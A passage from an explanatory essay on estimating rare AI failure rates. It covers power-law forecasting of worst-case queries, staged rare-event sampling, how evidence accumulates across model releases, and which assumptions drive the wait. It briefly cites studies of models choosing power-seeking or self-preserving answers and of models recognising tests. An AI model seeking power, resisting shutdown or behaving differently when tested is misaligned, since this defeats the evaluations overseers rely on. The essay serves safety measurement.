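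Running more tests on each release reduces *s* and therefore the uncertainty about the current model, but it cannot remove the uncertainty about the next one. If the typical change between releases is a factor of two, even a perfect test of today's model would leave a 95% range of nearly a factor of four in either direction for its successor.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

The rule of three counts every clean run the same, even though some come close to failing, and AI researchers can measure how close. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses a query's elicitation probability, which is the probability that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. A query with an elicitation probability of one in 10,000 will look safe in almost any ordinary test. Researchers can still detect the danger by sampling many answers, or by calculating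 the probability of a specific harmful answer directly from the model.

They forecast the elicitation probability of the worst query in a large batch. They found that the logarithm of this probability follows a power law in the number of queries, so its growth in a small test indicates how it will grow in a large deployment.

| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the worst query | Source |
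|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 | Forecast |

The number of zeros halves with each row. A tester who took one answer per query would almost certainly see no failures in 1,000 queries, and would have no sign that a deployment a hundred times larger would include a query that fails one time in ten.

Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 queries for each substance, fitted a line to the ten highest scores in a small sample, and compared the resulting forecast with the remaining queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst query's probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across all combinations of sample size and deployment size,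 72% of forecasts were that close. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. In a second experiment, they forecast how often different instructions would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. These forecasts were off by a factor of about eleven on average, compared with more than 10,000 for the simpler method.

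Even a forecast accurate only to within a factor of ten would be very useful for a rate that might otherwise lie anywhere between one in a thousand and one in a billion. The more important question is how far the line can be extended. The largest test extrapolated over three powers of ten, but deployed models handle billions of queries a day, and going from 1,000 queries to a billion means extrapolating over six.

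Other researchers are trying to measure very small probabilities more directly. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that events nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent once a model is widely used. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) addresses probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, where running the model and counting failures takes too much computing.

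One approach divides the path to a rare event into stages and estimates the chance of passing each one. Suppose a failure with a probability of one in a billion has three stages, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of leading to the next. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, about 96,000 runs per stage are enough to estimate each chance to within 20%, so 288,000 runs give the whole probability to within about 35%. Counting the failures directly would take 32 billion runs for the same accuracy. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses a related idea. It repeatedly moves computing effort towards half-written answers that seem likely to end in the failure, judged from the model's internal activity. Such methods work only if the researcher can recognise the early stages of a failure, which is much easier for a known kind of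 harmful answer than for a plan that nobody has thought of.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) used 30% of a set of 7,725 queries to reliably forecast the worst risk among the other 70%. This is a fairly easy test, because the second group was little more than twice as large as the first and contained the same sort of queries.

Jones and colleagues likewise assume that the queries in testing and in use come from the same distribution. That assumption fails when attackers adapt to a model's defences, when ordinary users find new uses for it, or when the model recognises tests. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reduces the mismatch by having a new model respond to a sample of real traffic. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.91 with the later rates on a logarithmic scale. They were more accurate than assuming the previous model's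 rate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less. Using real traffic is probably the best available way to reduce the mismatch, but that traffic cannot include situations that arise only once models are more capable.

### How many models would the wait outlast?

AI developers release new models every few months. At one every three months, the 4.4 years of the second case would cover about 17 models, and the 301 years of the first would cover about 1,200. A quiet three months in the second case multiplies the odds of safety by only 1.19, so the observer learns very little about each model before the next one is released. Even the hopeful second case therefore depends on treating the 17 models as one system with one hazard.

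An alternative is to count each model as a single trial of the developer's methods. In Littlewood and Strigini's formula, if *n* products in a row have been safe and the observer began with no opinion about the method, the probability that the next one is safe is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ten safe models give 92%. Reaching 95% takes 18 models, or four and a half years at one every three months, and reaching 99% takes 98, or more than 24 years. This also assumes that building the next model is the same kind of task as building the earlier ones. Littlewood and Strigini thought that assumption would probably fail even for ordinary software, and it looks even weaker for AI models whose abilities keep growing.

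Laboratory tests can keep up with the releases. A million runs without a failure before launch would put an upper bound of about three in a million on the failure rate in the tested situations, and the forecasting methods above can estimate lower rates from fewer runs. For a failure that is easy to notice and does limited harm, public use gives evidence even faster. At a billion queries a day, three days without a failure would lower the bound to one in a billion. Neither testing nor public use helps much with a catastrophe that needs an unusual opportunity, since most of those queries would give the model no chance to cause one.

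### Which assumption matters most?

Changing one assumption at a time in the second case shows how much each affects the wait.

| Assumption | Quiet years needed |
|---|---|
| Second case as stated | 4.4 |
| Observer starts with an 80% probability on the high hazard | 6.4 |
| Observer wants odds of 100 to 1 | 6.7 |
| High hazard gives warning in 10% of years instead of 50% | 30 |
| 10% chance that a high hazard gives no warning | 69 |
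| Precursors tell the observer nothing | 301 |

The link between precursors and catastrophe affects the learning time far more than the prior or the required odds do. In this example, moving the prior from 50% to 80% adds only two years, while modest doubt about the warnings adds more than sixty. Drift is also among the most important factors, because it can make the wait endless. Arguments about AI risk usually focus on the prior, which does matter a great deal for what to do today.

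Drift is the easier of the two to measure. Developers can run the same tests on each new model, compare the results with real use and publish how much the rates changed. They can also count precursors if they agree on what to count and search their records. The fraction of precursors that would become catastrophes is much harder to measure, because measuring it directly would require catastrophes. Researchers could estimate part of it in stages by replaying an incident in an isolated copy of the system, removing one safeguard at a time and recording how often the model goes further. But nobody can replay the last stages, in which real people and institutions would have to respond.
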